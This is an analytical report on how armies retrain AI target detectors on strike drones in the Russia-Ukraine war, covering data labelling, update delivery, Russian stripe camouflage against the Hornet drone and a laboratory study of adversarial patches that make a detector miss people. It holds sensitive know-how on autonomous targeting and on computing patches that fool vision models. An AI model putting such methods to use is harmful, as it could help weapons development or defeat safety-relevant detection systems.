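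If drawing and checking the boxes on one frame takes 30 seconds, labelling 5 million frames takes over 41,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work for one person. CSIS found that the ministry lacked the staff for this and relied on volunteers and private companies. To keep their labels consistent, the Avengers team wrote rules covering matters such as image resolution, season and metadata. Without such rules, one volunteer might label a burnt-out tank as a tank while another leaves it out, and the model would be trained on contradictory labels. Walrus told Euromaidan Press that labelling and cleaning data, along with training, is always the most expensive and time-consuming part, and that the quality of the labels matters far more than the quality of the model.

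Labelling is a heavy burden when an army builds its first dataset, but correcting a single known fault takes much less labelling. At the same 30 seconds a frame, five people could label 2,000 pictures of striped trucks in under four hours. The army may not have that many pictures, though, when a disguise is new.

Disguises also weaken the main way of saving labour, which is to have a model help with annotation. The Avengers team built models to help its analysts do this. Usually, the existing model draws the boxes and people only correct them. This works well for ordinary trucks but badly for trucks the model misses, because there is no box to correct and a tired labeller may accept the empty frame. If the disguise is good, the labeller may also need a thermal image or a view from another angle to know that a vehicle is there.

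In June 2026 the American company Enabled Intelligence offered a much larger collection for sale. DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026) reports that the footage is already labelled and validated, and available to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries. The labels cover aerial objects, types of vehicle and activity on the ground. At 30 frames a second, half a million hours comes to 54 billion frames, so people can't have drawn boxes on more than a small sample. Software may have produced most of the labels, or the labels may describe whole clips. Peter Kant, the company's chief executive, did not disclose where the footage came from or who is buying it. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency gave the same company a labelling contract worth up to $708 million over seven years.

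An archive like this mainly helps make a model robust when it is first fielded, because it can show Russian trucks in snow, mud and smoke, with and without nets. It can't include a pattern that crews first painted last week, so an army also needs a small supply of fresh images. For an update, the age of the newest relevant images matters more than the total hours of footage, although supporters of fast updating sometimes cite the size of Ukraine's data as though that were enough.

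The best public figure for how long it takes to gather fresh data comes from Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by sound and costs about $500 a station. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train the model, according to CSIS, and then updates all the stations remotely. This is easier in some ways than retraining a model on combat footage to counter deception, because the stations stay in one place and new drone engines aren't designed to sound like something else. Even so, collecting the data alone takes well over the 24 to 72 hours that West and colleagues propose for a whole update.

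### Who may train on Ukraine's data

Ukraine has spent 2026 opening this data to more developers, which could ease the shortage of engineers, though not of fresh images. The first step, in January, was Brave1 Dataroom, a secure computing environment built on software from the American company Palantir. Ukrainian firms that pass a security check can train and test models there. Digital State UA's *Ukraine Launches Brave1 Dataroom with Palantir to Train AI Models* describes the Dataroom's first collections as visual and thermal images of aerial targets, with Shahed-type attack drones as a priority. By June more than 100 companies had access, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

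That first focus makes sense for a country under nightly drone attack, but the Dataroom's early work has little bearing on recognising painted trucks. A Shahed in the sky is a small object against a fairly plain background, while a truck in a tree line sits in a cluttered scene that its crew can rearrange. A National Guard developer known as "Jack" told Euromaidan Press that spotting a Shahed at long range and tracking a quadcopter at 200 metres are already different problems that need separate training and evaluation.

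On 12 March 2026 the ministry announced that companies from allied countries could also train models on its battlefield data. Macaulay sees this as a change in kind, from giving a single supplier historical data to running a platform where many firms train on data that Ukraine keeps updating. In August the ministry opened the platform to Ukrainian defence companies under the name Avengers Labs. Its archive includes tanks, artillery, air-defence systems and infantry as well as drones, so it is much more relevant to the problem of disguised vehicles. Before the platform had that name, CSIS had already found that the Avengers team was letting vetted developers train on selected footage. A drone maker could ask for images that matched its product's camera, resolution and flying height.

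Britain was the first foreign country to sign up, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*, dated 24 August. A month later, Mukhina (2026) reported in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* that up to 12 British defence firms would be able to use the platform. Denmark followed in November with a letter of intent on AI and data. Singsit (2026) describes the letter in *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access* as an agreement to expand cooperation, but it is only an early step towards Danish engineers training models.

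These firms cannot copy or extract the footage. Developers submit their training and validation code, and the platform runs it on the data, as Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, explained in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*. This protects the units in the footage and lets everyone train on the latest version of one archive. It probably also makes it harder to diagnose a model's errors. An engineer whose model misses a tenth of all trucks would normally look through the missed trucks and notice that most of them have stripes. If the engineer can see only scores, someone inside the ministry has to review the images instead.

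Having more developers does not necessarily speed up updates for the soldiers who sent in the footage. A British company may use Ukrainian images to build a product for British bases. One of the first joint pilot projects does this with a sensor made from buried fibre-optic cable. Ukraine gets faster updates only when a retrained model comes back and is installed on drones its own units fly.

### Training, checking and shrinking the model

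Once the images are labelled, engineers usually train the current detector further on them, along with a larger number of old images so that it doesn't get worse at finding undisguised trucks. For a small detector and a few thousand new images, this can take only hours on a single powerful graphics processor. Halving a ten-hour run saves five hours, which matters little if the team has waited a week for the pictures.

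Ukrainian developers have made this step cheaper by keeping their models small. The Avengers team found that several specialised models, each trained for one type of drone or satellite image, were much more accurate than one comprehensive model. Companies that make onboard software also favour small models because cheap chips can run them quickly. ZIR, a Ukrainian firm that makes a guidance module, trained its detector on open-source data. Such data lets a small company retrain without waiting for the ministry, but the company then depends on what soldiers and bloggers post.

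The next step is to test the model on images from flights that were not used in training. If one frame from a video goes into training and the next goes into the test, the two are nearly identical, and the model's score will be far too high. The Avengers team keeps a validation set that shares nothing with its main dataset. It includes examples of a given Russian tank in different colours, under camouflage, behind bushes and beneath an anti-drone net, so it partly tests the model on disguises.

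A team will have few pictures of a new disguise, and any it holds back for testing can't be used for training. Suppose it has 250 usable pictures of striped trucks and holds back 50. If the retrained model finds the truck in 45 of those, its measured success rate is 90 per cent, but with so few test pictures the true rate could plausibly be between 79 and 96 per cent. The uncertainty is even wider because many of the 50 will show the same few trucks. Collecting more pictures would narrow the range but lengthen the delay. Trials with real drones also need scarce facilities. Ukraine's Iron Range testing ground, which serves makers of many kinds of weapon, carried out just over 550 tests in its first year, according to UNITED24 Media. How much checking an army can safely skip is a separate question, because an update can break what worked before.

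A model that passes its tests on a server may still be too large or too slow for the drone. The most common remedy is quantisation, which stores each parameter with less precision. A detector with 10 million parameters takes up about 40 megabytes if each parameter uses 32 bits and about 10 megabytes if each uses 8. Engineers can also prune the model by removing connections that contribute little, or train a smaller model to imitate the large one. They then convert the result into the format the drone's chip requires.

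These changes slightly alter the model's scores, so a truck that barely passed the threshold before may fall below it afterwards. It is safer to repeat the checks on the shrunken version, ideally on the actual chip. Better hardware would relax the constraint, and one of the joint British and Ukrainian projects is to explore low-power AI chips for future drones, though this would not help drones that have already been built.

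### Getting the model onto the drones

The last step is installing the new model, and its difficulty depends on where the detector runs. Avengers runs on servers, so one installation updates the model for every video stream at once. A strike drone that must find targets after losing its link needs its own copy, so the new file has to reach each aircraft separately.

The file can travel over a network straight to the drone, as a true over-the-air update, or a technician can load it before launch by cable, from a laptop or with a memory stick. File size is rarely the obstacle, since ten megabytes takes 80 seconds over a one-megabit link and about 27 minutes over a poor one of 50 kilobits a second. But a stored drone can't receive the file over a network because its power is off and its radio is silent, and soldiers near the front have good reasons to keep it that way, because Russian receivers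 can locate transmitters. Red Hat, an American software company that sells to armed forces, says military devices at the front synchronise only occasionally, over private 5G or satellite links, and often work with no connection.

Loading updates by hand avoids the radio but takes technicians' time. If each drone needs five minutes on a cable, one technician needs 83 hours to update 1,000 drones. A unit that updates each drone just before it flies spreads this work out and always uses the latest file it has, but this adds five minutes of preparation in a place where the crew may be under fire.

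For expendable drones, it is easier to install the new model on the production line and let the old stock run out than to update stored drones. A unit that uses up its supply in three weeks will have the new model in about three weeks plus the time from factory to front. This suits cheap FPV drones, which units use up quickly, but it would not work for a peacetime army whose drones might sit in a depot for years.

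Memory sticks and similar media remain common where networks are deliberately isolated. Mitchell (2026) reports in *DroneShield launches software update for air-gapped users* that the counter-drone company DroneShield released software in July 2026 that customers on such networks can install this way. It was the company's third-quarter release and followed one for the second quarter. DroneShield's product detects drones' radio signals, so it isn't directly comparable with an image detector, but quarterly updates would be far too slow to counter fresh paint on targets.

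However an update arrives, the drone should refuse a file that an enemy has altered. The usual safeguard is a digital signature. The maker's computer calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. The drone recalculates the fingerprint, uses a matching public key to check it against the signed one, and rejects the file if they differ. Changing even one bit of the file changes the fingerprint. Encryption hides the file's contents from anyone who intercepts it or recovers a crashed drone. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies encrypt their onboard software because Russia can copy a drone's hardware in weeks but needs much longer to reproduce encrypted software.

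A signature shows who released the file and that nobody changed it on the way, but not whether the model is any good or whether the maker's own servers had been compromised when it signed. According to *German Military Grounds Quantum Systems Drones Following Reported Cyberattack* (Paganini, 2026), the German drone maker Quantum Systems confirmed a cyberattack in November 2026 that reports linked to a malicious update. A signature also doesn't protect against an enemy who has corrupted the training images.

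The variety of drones multiplies all this work. According to CSIS, Ukraine introduced more than 200 domestically made types of unmanned aircraft between February 2022 and the end of 2024. Most did not carry a detector, but those that do may use different cameras and chips. A company that supports three cameras and two chips may need to convert and check six versions of each update separately. Fitting the module to a new type of drone takes even longer. ZIR needs several weeks to a month to integrate its kit, because each type requires manual adjustment. Standard modules such as Skynode S should help, since one file can then serve tens of thousands of similar aircraft.

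Red Hat describes a demonstration in which a defence contractor installed a new AI model on drones in flight without interrupting their mission. It does not name the contractor or give details of the radio link. In-flight updates are of little use to an FPV drone with a few minutes of battery, but they could matter more for a reconnaissance drone that stays up for hours and keeps a good connection.

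### STARK's Continuum system

The German company STARK, which builds the Virtus attack drone, makes the most ambitious public claim about the whole chain. In a product description titled *AGENTIC C2 SOFTWARE FOR MULTI-DOMAIN OPERATIONS*, the company says that competitors take months to update, while its own pipeline "retrains and redeploys mission-critical AI in hours" from real-time battlefield data.

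How believable the claim is depends on when the few hours begin. If they begin once a labelled set of images is ready, a few hours for training, conversion and transmission is quite believable. If they begin when a drone first sees a truck with new stripes, STARK would also have to notice the failure, gather enough pictures and label them in that time, which would be far faster than anything else in the public record. STARK doesn't define the period, name an occasion on which it did this, or say how many drones were involved.

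UNN's *German drones for Ukraine to receive "express updates" directly on the battlefield* gives more detail, but only about delivering updates. It relays reports by two specialist outlets, Defense Express and hartpunkt, on STARK Continuum, a system that STARK built with IBM Germany. The system installs new software versions on each drone securely, without memory sticks, which can carry malware. Operators could load mission-specific software just before launch or update drones after long storage, though Defense Express cautioned that older drones may also need new hardware.

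Storage matters greatly for STARK's intended customer. STARK (2026) announced that it will deliver several thousand attack drones within two years of their passing qualification, under a contract the German parliament's budget committee approved in February 2026. Unless Germany goes to war, most of those drones will sit in depots while Russian camouflage changes. The army can't wait for old stock to be used up, so it needs a way to update the model on thousands of stored drones before fighting starts. The ability to update therefore supports robustness at fielding, because the army can enter the war with a detector trained on last month's disguises rather than those from the year of purchase.

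Continuum also shows how security can delay updates. It works through the German armed forces' own network, and an update becomes available only after someone uploads it to German military servers. This gives Germany control over what goes onto its weapons. But Virtus drones are already in use in Ukraine, and UNN reports that nobody yet knows whether Continuum can work fully there. If it can't, Ukrainian crews, who face new disguises every week, may have to update the same drone by a slower route than German crews.

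### How often do developers retrain the models on strike drones?

There is no public answer to this question for either army. Ukraine's ministry says it adds training data every day, but that doesn't mean that anyone has trained a new model on the data or installed one on drones. CSIS reports that developers can update their small models quickly but doesn't say how often they do. In 2022, volunteers reportedly restored Ukrainian drones' ability to see through camouflage within days, but that account covers only one episode.

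Neither side has published how long it takes to get from the first failure to a corrected model, what share of drones at the front carry the latest version, or the detection rate on a specific disguise before and after retraining. Secrecy is an obvious reason, since a Russian commander who knew that Ukraine needed 12 days to adapt to new paint would know to repaint every 12 days. Or perhaps nobody has the numbers. To calculate the delay, an army must know when a disguise first worked, and analysts are least likely to have watched the footage that would show this.

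Judging by these steps, developers probably retrain server models like Avengers most often, because new data arrives there daily and one installation serves everyone. Models for standard modules on large fleets should come next, and those for small makers' own hardware last. Developers may seldom have a reason to retrain against paint for FPV drones that only lock onto what the pilot has selected. Drones that search for targets by themselves beyond the reach of a radio link need new models most, but they send back the least footage of their own mistakes.

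## How fast have the two sides adapted in the Russia–Ukraine war?

The Hornet is Ukraine's best-known drone that can search for targets by itself. In late May 2026 Russian crews began painting bold stripes on their trucks, apparently to defeat it. This is the clearest public case of an army trying to deceive the AI on an enemy's weapons, but reporting on it nearly stops after the first two weeks. There is much more evidence with dates on how quickly the two armies have answered each other's jammers, cables and interceptors, but it is hard to know how much of it applies to software that detects targets.

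### The campaign against Russian trucks

*American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026), which relies largely on Russian examinations of wreckage, dates the Hornet drone's arrival in Ukraine to the spring of 2025. The basic version flies about 50 kilometres. In early winter, engineers from the First Corps Azov, part of Ukraine's National Guard, began testing Hornets with modified engines and Starlink satellite terminals. After about a month of tests, they first used the modified drones in combat in January or February 2026, according to a corps drone officer in The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*. By June the corps could reach 250 kilometres.

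The officer gave two reasons for striking so far back. Russia can't guard every road across such a large area, and vehicles there carry more. A car near the front might carry 40 litres of fuel, while a tanker truck far behind the front carries several tonnes.

Footage of Hornet drones hitting trucks appeared on social media on 13 April (Khomenko, *Ukraine’s “Hornet” Drone Is Now Hunting Russian Trucks on Its Own*). On 27 May Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov announced a "logistics lockdown" to expand the campaign (Gwara Media, 2026). Ukraine's General Staff counted 483, 524 and 384 destroyed Russian trucks over the three days from 30 May. The average of 463 a day was more than five times the daily average since February 2022 (Euromaidan Press, 2026). These totals are not limited to trucks hit by Hornets.

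A Hornet usually follows a road at an altitude of up to 200 metres and a speed of 100 to 120 kilometres an hour. Its cameras can pick out a target at 300 to 500 metres, a distance the drone covers in roughly 9 to 18 seconds. Paint on a truck therefore has to fool the detector only for that long, but the detector examines many frames in that time, and a single score above the threshold may be enough to mark the truck.

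### Stripes and swirls

On 30 May the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express reported a sighting of a KamAZ truck covered in black and white stripes, according to Khomenko, in *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*. The next day, *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026), from the Russian site www1.ru, described the paint, which ran from the cab to the wheels, as an adaptation against the Hornet's cameras. By 1 June there were at least two patterns. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, showed a KamAZ with roughly straight stripes and a Ural truck with leaf-like swirls.

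RFE/RL suggested that the swirls might be a sign of the patterns already evolving, but they are very unlikely to have been a reply to a Ukrainian update. Only about two days separate the first reports of stripes from the pictures of swirls. In that time Ukraine would have had to collect images, retrain a model and install it on Hornets, and Russian crews would have had to notice the difference and repaint. The stripes may be somewhat older than the first photographs, but more likely different crews tried different designs at about the same time. The swirls do show how easily crews can vary the paint.

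The stripes resemble the dazzle paint that the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for British warships in 1917. A submarine crew had to estimate a ship's course and speed before firing a torpedo, and the bold shapes made this harder. Defense Express pointed out that image-recognition software doesn't rely on such estimates, so the paint's record at sea is little evidence of how well stripes protect trucks. If the stripes work, it is because they make the truck look unlike the images the software was trained on.

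Russia's reaction time depends on the starting point. The first reports of paint came three days after Fedorov's announcement, almost seven weeks after the April footage, about four months after Azov's first combat flights with the modified drone, and roughly a year after Hornets reached Ukraine. Seven weeks to four months is probably the fairest range, because these cheap drones began to reach trucks far behind the front in early 2026.

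### What retraining on the stripes would take

Todd Humphreys told RFE/RL that engineers would need to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of vehicles with dazzle paint. Russia could then change the paint, and the engineers would have to retrain the classifier again. Humphreys therefore expected any particular paint job to work only briefly.

Engineers can use software to draw stripes, swirls and other patterns on labelled pictures of ordinary trucks, so they may not need thousands of photographs of real striped ones. Newdick notes that developers can train recognition algorithms quickly in a digital environment, but considers it unclear how hard it would be to overcome an endless supply of patterns. Artificial stripes may also lack the mud, shadows and wear of real ones, so engineers would still want real examples for testing. Russian bloggers have posted a few photographs of the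 striped trucks.

Real footage should be easier to get from a modified Hornet than from many other strike drones. If the drone has a Starlink connection, the operator can watch live video and may see a striped truck that the software has failed to mark. The operator then has a warning that the detector is failing and a picture to retrain it with.

Turning that picture into a new model may involve the manufacturer. Azov changes engines and communications itself, but Rozouvan reports that the American maker, Perennial Autonomy, developed the Hornet's targeting AI in-house. Either the footage has to reach the company, or the company has to give Ukrainians the means to retrain the model. It isn't publicly known which happens, if either. Relying on the company could be a disadvantage, since Lord and Patt found that units with their own programmers got better results.

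The paint could also make the truck easier to target. Nothing else on the battlefield looks like a zebra-striped KamAZ, so Newdick suggests that developers could train a drone to look for the pattern. In Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a syndicated France 24 report, Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, warns that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. This is a serious objection because civilian and military vehicles share the roads where Hornets search for targets.

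The Brave1 spokesman came closest to officially confirming a race, telling RFE/RL that Russian forces are "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukraine is continuously adapting too, but declined to discuss specifics. *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), a note from Humphreys's research group, the Radionavigation Laboratory, presents this remark alongside the retraining cycle as if the remark confirmed it. But the spokesman did not say that anyone had retrained a detector, and adapting could also mean fitting a different camera or telling operators to watch for stripes.

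### Reasons to doubt the paint

Marijan and Defense Express both point out that stripes don't hide a truck's heat. Newdick adds that longer-wavelength infrared cameras are the least likely to have trouble with the patterns. Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence think tank, told France 24 that the outcome also depends on whether Russia combines the paint with thermal camouflage.

This objection applies less to the Hornet than to many other drones. Shumlianskyi reports that it has two daytime cameras, one facing forward and one facing down. Russian reports of a thermal camera began only in early spring 2026 and described it as experimental. According to Euromaidan Press (2026), Ukraine's defence ministry says that AI on its strike drones can tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat. But a Hornet with only daytime cameras can't detect a warm engine under the stripes,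 and the paint changes the surface its cameras record.

Human operators are a better reason for doubt, because a person watching the video may notice a striped truck sooner than a plain green one. Newdick thinks the paint has value only where Ukrainians are unlikely to see the truck, even through a camera. The Azov officer said that a Hornet can recognise and engage a target without its operator, but that the corps's policy is to leave the decision to a person. This policy counters the paint only if the person is watching the road. Azov also uses AI so that it can launch several drones at once, and an operator who waits for the software to flag something may never look at a truck it missed.

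Major Mykola Kolesnyk, commander of Ukraine's 422nd Separate Unmanned Systems Regiment, gave the most confident dismissal. United24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) quotes him as saying on 3 June that the paint "will not prevent us in any way" from burning the vehicles. He gave no figures and was speaking only four days after the Defense Express report. He was also talking about loitering munitions in general, many of which have a human pilot. As a Ukrainian commander, he has an interest in persuading Russian crews that painting is a waste of time.

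One of the Russian bloggers who publicised the trucks was also sceptical, despite having less reason to be. France 24 quotes the blogger as saying that the paint was unlikely to affect modern AI algorithms, though only combat use would show this for certain.

### Did the paint or the retraining work?

Nobody has published a detection rate for painted trucks, or an account of engineers retraining the Hornet's model to recognise them. In June, the Azov officer told The War Zone that no Russian countermeasure was effective yet, but that one might emerge in a month or so. The officer said Ukraine had already prepared answers to the countermeasures it expected, but did not describe them.

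The best later evidence is indirect. Rozouvan's source said that most of the Hornets Ukraine used over the summer had AI guidance and targeting. Ukraine is unlikely to have kept relying on the AI if paint had made it useless. The AI may have remained useful because the paint failed from the start, because engineers corrected the model, or because most Russian trucks stayed green. Operators may also have picked out the striped trucks themselves. In July, Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), which summarises an article in The Economist, still described battlefield drones as flown by remote human operators.

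Total truck losses can't show whether the stripes work. If one truck in 20 had stripes, and the stripes halved the chance that a drone would hit it, total losses would fall by 2.5 per cent. The General Staff's count fell by 27 per cent between 31 May and 1 June alone, so daily variation would hide an effect of that size. Independent counts are also much smaller than the General Staff's. According to RBC-Ukraine (2026), the French analyst Clément Molin verified at least 500 strikes on trucks and transport vehicles in a period that began on 1 May, while the General Staff counted 1,391 destroyed trucks in three days.

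Russia was also trying other defences. The Azov officer described nets deep inside Russian-held territory and people with shotguns every 50 metres along critical roads. That spacing requires 2,000 people on duty at once for 100 kilometres of road. White paint is so cheap by comparison that it could be worth using even if it rarely worked. Any later fall in truck losses might be due to the nets or the guns rather than the paint, though Shumlianskyi reports that Russians consider nets ineffective against the Hornet.

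A fairer test would compare the share of painted trucks in traffic with their share among the trucks that Hornets hit. If one in 10 trucks on a highway had stripes but only one in 40 of the trucks hit did, the paint would probably be working, provided painted and unpainted trucks drove at similar times and places. Ukrainian reconnaissance footage might contain the data for this comparison. Videos of burning striped trucks would not be enough, because they leave out the striped trucks that escaped.

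### Satellite-guided shells and radio links

The best-known measured countermeasure in the war is Russia's jamming of Excalibur shells in 2023, an older case that did not involve images. The shells use satellite signals to steer towards a set of coordinates, and the jamming degraded those signals. Lord and Patt reported that the shells' efficiency collapsed over six weeks, which shows how quickly an enemy can devalue an expensive weapon that worked well at first. Their figures are less useful for estimating how quickly the weapon's owner can recover, because they end with the decline.

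In the first year of the war, both armies relied on commercial quadcopters that used a standard frequency, which made them easy to jam. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) reports that within months, operators of the popular Mavic model received new firmware (the basic software stored on a device) that let them change frequencies. This firmware updated drones already in use, but engineers could write it without collecting or labelling any images because they already knew which signal Russia was jamming.

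The Azov officer said that GPS may work today but not in a month, and that Russia may jam a whole set of drone frequencies within a month of Ukraine using it. The officer added that everything from navigation to control systems can change in three months. These figures are rough, and the officer was arguing that every unit needs its own drone workshop, but Lord and Patt give a similar estimate, that a radio lasts about three months.

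Replies to jamming can be much faster than that. Hoagland described Ukrainian engineers getting drones flying again in a day or two. If new frequencies last a month and replacing them takes two days, a unit has a working link about 93 per cent of the time. Speed helps a lot there, but it is not publicly known how long a paint scheme keeps fooling a detector or how long a corrected model takes to arrive.

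Even the Hornet's resistance to jamming comes largely from decisions its designers made beforehand. Its video link uses bands that typical Russian drone detectors don't cover. Its control link, Shumlianskyi reports, uses bands that are common on Russian handheld radios, so a Russian unit that jams the drone may also jam itself. Russia can learn which bands the drone uses from wreckage, but may still find the choice of control bands hard to exploit.

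### The spread of fibre-optic drones

Radio jamming cannot stop drones controlled through fibre-optic cable, but their use in the war shows how slowly even a proven countermeasure can spread. Published videos show Russian fibre-optic drone strikes from August 2024, disproportionately in Russia's Kursk region, which Ukrainian troops had entered that month. The Atlantic Council credits these drones with helping to make Ukraine's position there unsustainable, and Ukraine withdrew in March 2025.

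A year after those first attacks, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, acknowledged that Russia still led in the number and range of its fibre-optic drones. Euromaidan Press (2025) attributed part of the lead to Russia's close ties with China, the world's leader in fibre optics. In January 2026 Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) still judged Ukraine to be behind. The outgoing defence minister said the armed forces had received 352,000 fibre-optic drones since July 2025. One National Guard officer estimated that the state directly supplied no more than about a third of what units needed.

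The size of the gap is uncertain. Ukraine's 352,000 drones over six months comes to almost 59,000 a month, more than the 50,000 a month that a Russian manufacturer claimed for Russia. One of the figures may be wrong, or Ukraine may have trailed more in range and quality than in numbers. Vivdych reported that one Ukrainian force, the National Guard, had switched to mostly fibre-optic drones by September 2026, about two years after the attacks in Kursk.

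Ukraine took two years because it had to obtain the cable, build the drones and get them to its units. The idea was already familiar. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, told France 24 that armies guided munitions by wire before they had more sophisticated wireless methods. A new AI model is far easier to copy than a spool of fibre, so a software update should take much less time. The two years are a better guide to how long it would take to give every Hornet a thermal camera.

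### Interceptor drones and navigation by image

Both armies now use interceptors, which are drones that attack other drones. One of these, Russia's Yolka, uses AI to home in on its target after launch and rams it, since it has no explosive warhead. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) relays a Russian blogger's claim that troops had used the Yolka since at least May 2025, along with footage from July of one hitting a Ukrainian drone. The blogger said that Russia would try to adapt it for use against long-range drones, and Meduza reports that Russia has since done so.

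This adaptation may have involved retraining, because a long-range fixed-wing drone looks different from the drones the Yolka first attacked. But neither account mentions retraining, and a change to the motor, launcher or guidance program could have been enough. Meduza reports that the interceptor works less well when launched towards the sun. Retraining would help little with this if glare has erased the target from the image.

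By autumn 2025, Russian developers were fitting drones with radio detectors to counter Ukraine's interceptors, according to the Institute for the Study of War. These detectors can warn of an approaching interceptor by picking up its transmissions. This was a different kind of response because it added new hardware and required no image recognition.

Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, reported in October that Russia's long-range Geran attack drones can now navigate using stored pictures of the terrain. This was about four years after Russia began using Gerans. That gap doesn't measure how long the software took to write, because jamming never fully stopped the drones and their designers had other remedies, such as the dedicated equipment Meduza mentions that resists jamming and false signals.

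As with an image-matching missile seeker, engineers may be able to update this software by loading newer pictures, for instance after heavy snow, without retraining a detector.

### The recorded replies compared

AI guidance for the last stretch of flight is itself a response to jamming. By Trench Art's dates, it came into large-scale use about three years after the full-scale war began. The table compares this with the other cases. "Tactics" here includes camouflage and the way troops use their equipment.

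| Weapon or countermeasure | Reply | Time taken | What changed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian camouflage and decoys, mid-2022 | Volunteers retrain the model on Ukrainian reconnaissance drones | Days | Model | West and colleagues |
| Jamming of Mavic quadcopters | Firmware that lets operators change frequency | Months | Other software | Meduza |
| Excalibur shells | Russian jamming of satellite signals | Six weeks | Hardware and tactics | Lord and Patt |
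| New Ukrainian drone frequencies | Russian jamming on those frequencies | About a month | Hardware and tactics | The War Zone |
| Russian jamming of a drone | New frequencies, antennas or navigation | Often a day or two | Hardware and other software | Hoagland |
| Jamming of radio-controlled drones | AI guidance in large-scale use | About three years | Model, other software and hardware | Trench Art |
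| Russian fibre-optic drones | Cable on 70 per cent of the National Guard's drones | About two years | Hardware | Vivdych |
| Ukrainian interceptor drones | Radio detectors on Russian drones | Not public | Hardware | Institute for the Study of War |
| Jamming of satellite navigation on Gerans | Navigation by stored images | About four years | Other software and hardware | Murdoch |
| Long-range Hornet strikes on trucks | Stripes and swirls | Seven weeks to four months | Tactics | Newdick |
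| Stripes and swirls | Unspecified Ukrainian adaptation | Not public | Not public | RFE/RL |

The times range from a day to four years partly because they measure different things. Hoagland's day or two is how long one group of engineers needed to get a drone flying again, while the figure for fibre-optic cable is how long a whole force took to adopt it. An army could produce a corrected detector in three days and still need two months to install it on most of its drones, and a reporter might truthfully give either figure.

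The short times are also likely to be biased towards success, because engineers talk about the radio they fixed overnight, while a fix that never worked has no completion time to report. The estimate that frequencies last a month is a round number from one officer. We can reasonably conclude from these cases that both armies often adapt within weeks, but we can't establish a typical delay.

### How much of the record concerns retraining?

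The mid-2022 case is the only one in which someone reportedly retrained a model to defeat visual deception and gave a time for it. The spread of AI guidance shows that Ukraine can put models on large numbers of drones, but it doesn't show that Ukraine can correct those models after the enemy has found a weakness. Retraining against stripes is plausible but unconfirmed.

Evidence of Russian retraining is weak. On 30 May 2026 Ukrainian forces released pictures of a truck that launches Fire Point attack drones, and on 3 June Russian forces released footage of a strike on a truck of the same type. Euromaidan Press suggested that Russia may have used the pictures as training images. If so, Russia retrained its software and struck a truck within four days of the pictures' release. But a Russian operator could have recognised the truck from the same pictures, and the outlet says only that the two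 releases may be related.

The other hint comes from a personal blog post, flyingpenguin's *Kherson Killer Robots Versus the Four Human Safari Defenses*, which cites Serhii Beskrestnov as saying that Russia uses its V2U attack drones to train its neural network. That would mean Russia is collecting combat data for its models, but the remark is second-hand and doesn't include how often Russia issues a new model. The post also describes a V2U that struck a public toilet instead of a vehicle.

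Public evidence of software updates is limited partly because outsiders can see physical changes more easily. Anyone can photograph a striped truck or a trailing cable, and Russian technicians can examine a Hornet's cameras and antennas. But a new AI model doesn't change how a drone looks, and encryption may hide it from whoever recovers the wreck. Ukraine could be retraining its detectors every week without the public knowing, so the lack of public detail is only weak evidence that retraining is rare or slow.

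The only public evidence of how long retraining takes in combat is one account from 2022, which gives the time as "days". The speed of radio repairs doesn't show how quickly a detector can be fixed, because a drone pilot notices a dead link at once and can check a new antenna with a short flight, while a detector's blind spot can't be noticed or checked that quickly.

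## What do experiments show about retraining against an attacker who adapts?

Unlike the two armies, laboratory researchers publish how well a detector works before and after retraining. They can devise a disguise, retrain a detector on it, devise another disguise against the retrained detector, and record the accuracy at each step. These experiments suggest that retraining works well against a known kind of trick but poorly against a new kind, and that a detector's design limits how much any update can achieve.

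### Patches and detectors trained against each other

Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, ran an experiment resembling the race between camouflage and retraining. They computed an adversarial patch that made YOLOv10, a detector fast enough for live video, miss people. They then trained the detector on pictures of people carrying that patch and computed a new patch against the retrained detector, repeating this through five rounds of retraining.

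To make a patch, the researchers held the detector's parameters fixed and started from random coloured pixels. A program pasted the patch onto people in photographs, varying its colour, size and perspective and rotating it by up to 30 degrees, so that it would work from more than one viewpoint. It then adjusted the pixels to lower the detector's score for a person. One patch took about 3.5 hours on a powerful graphics card.

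The detector was defended by adversarial training, in which each person in the training images had a 25 per cent chance of carrying a patch. With too few patches, the detector doesn't learn to resist them, but with too many, it may learn that a patch is part of what a person looks like and start reporting people who aren't there.

Bayer and colleagues ran the contest in four versions. The attacker made either one or three new patches per round, and the detector trained either on the newest patches alone or on all the patches so far. They scored the detectors from 0 to 1 by average precision, which rises when a detector finds more of the people, raises fewer false alarms and draws its boxes more accurately.

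The original detector scored 0.59 on ordinary pictures. Plain grey squares pasted onto half the people cut this to 0.52 because they hid part of each person. The researchers therefore attributed only the drop below the grey-square score to a patch's pattern. They tested with patches made in the same way as the training patches but not used in training. They also pasted patches where there was nobody, to catch detectors that had learned to report a person wherever a patch appeared.

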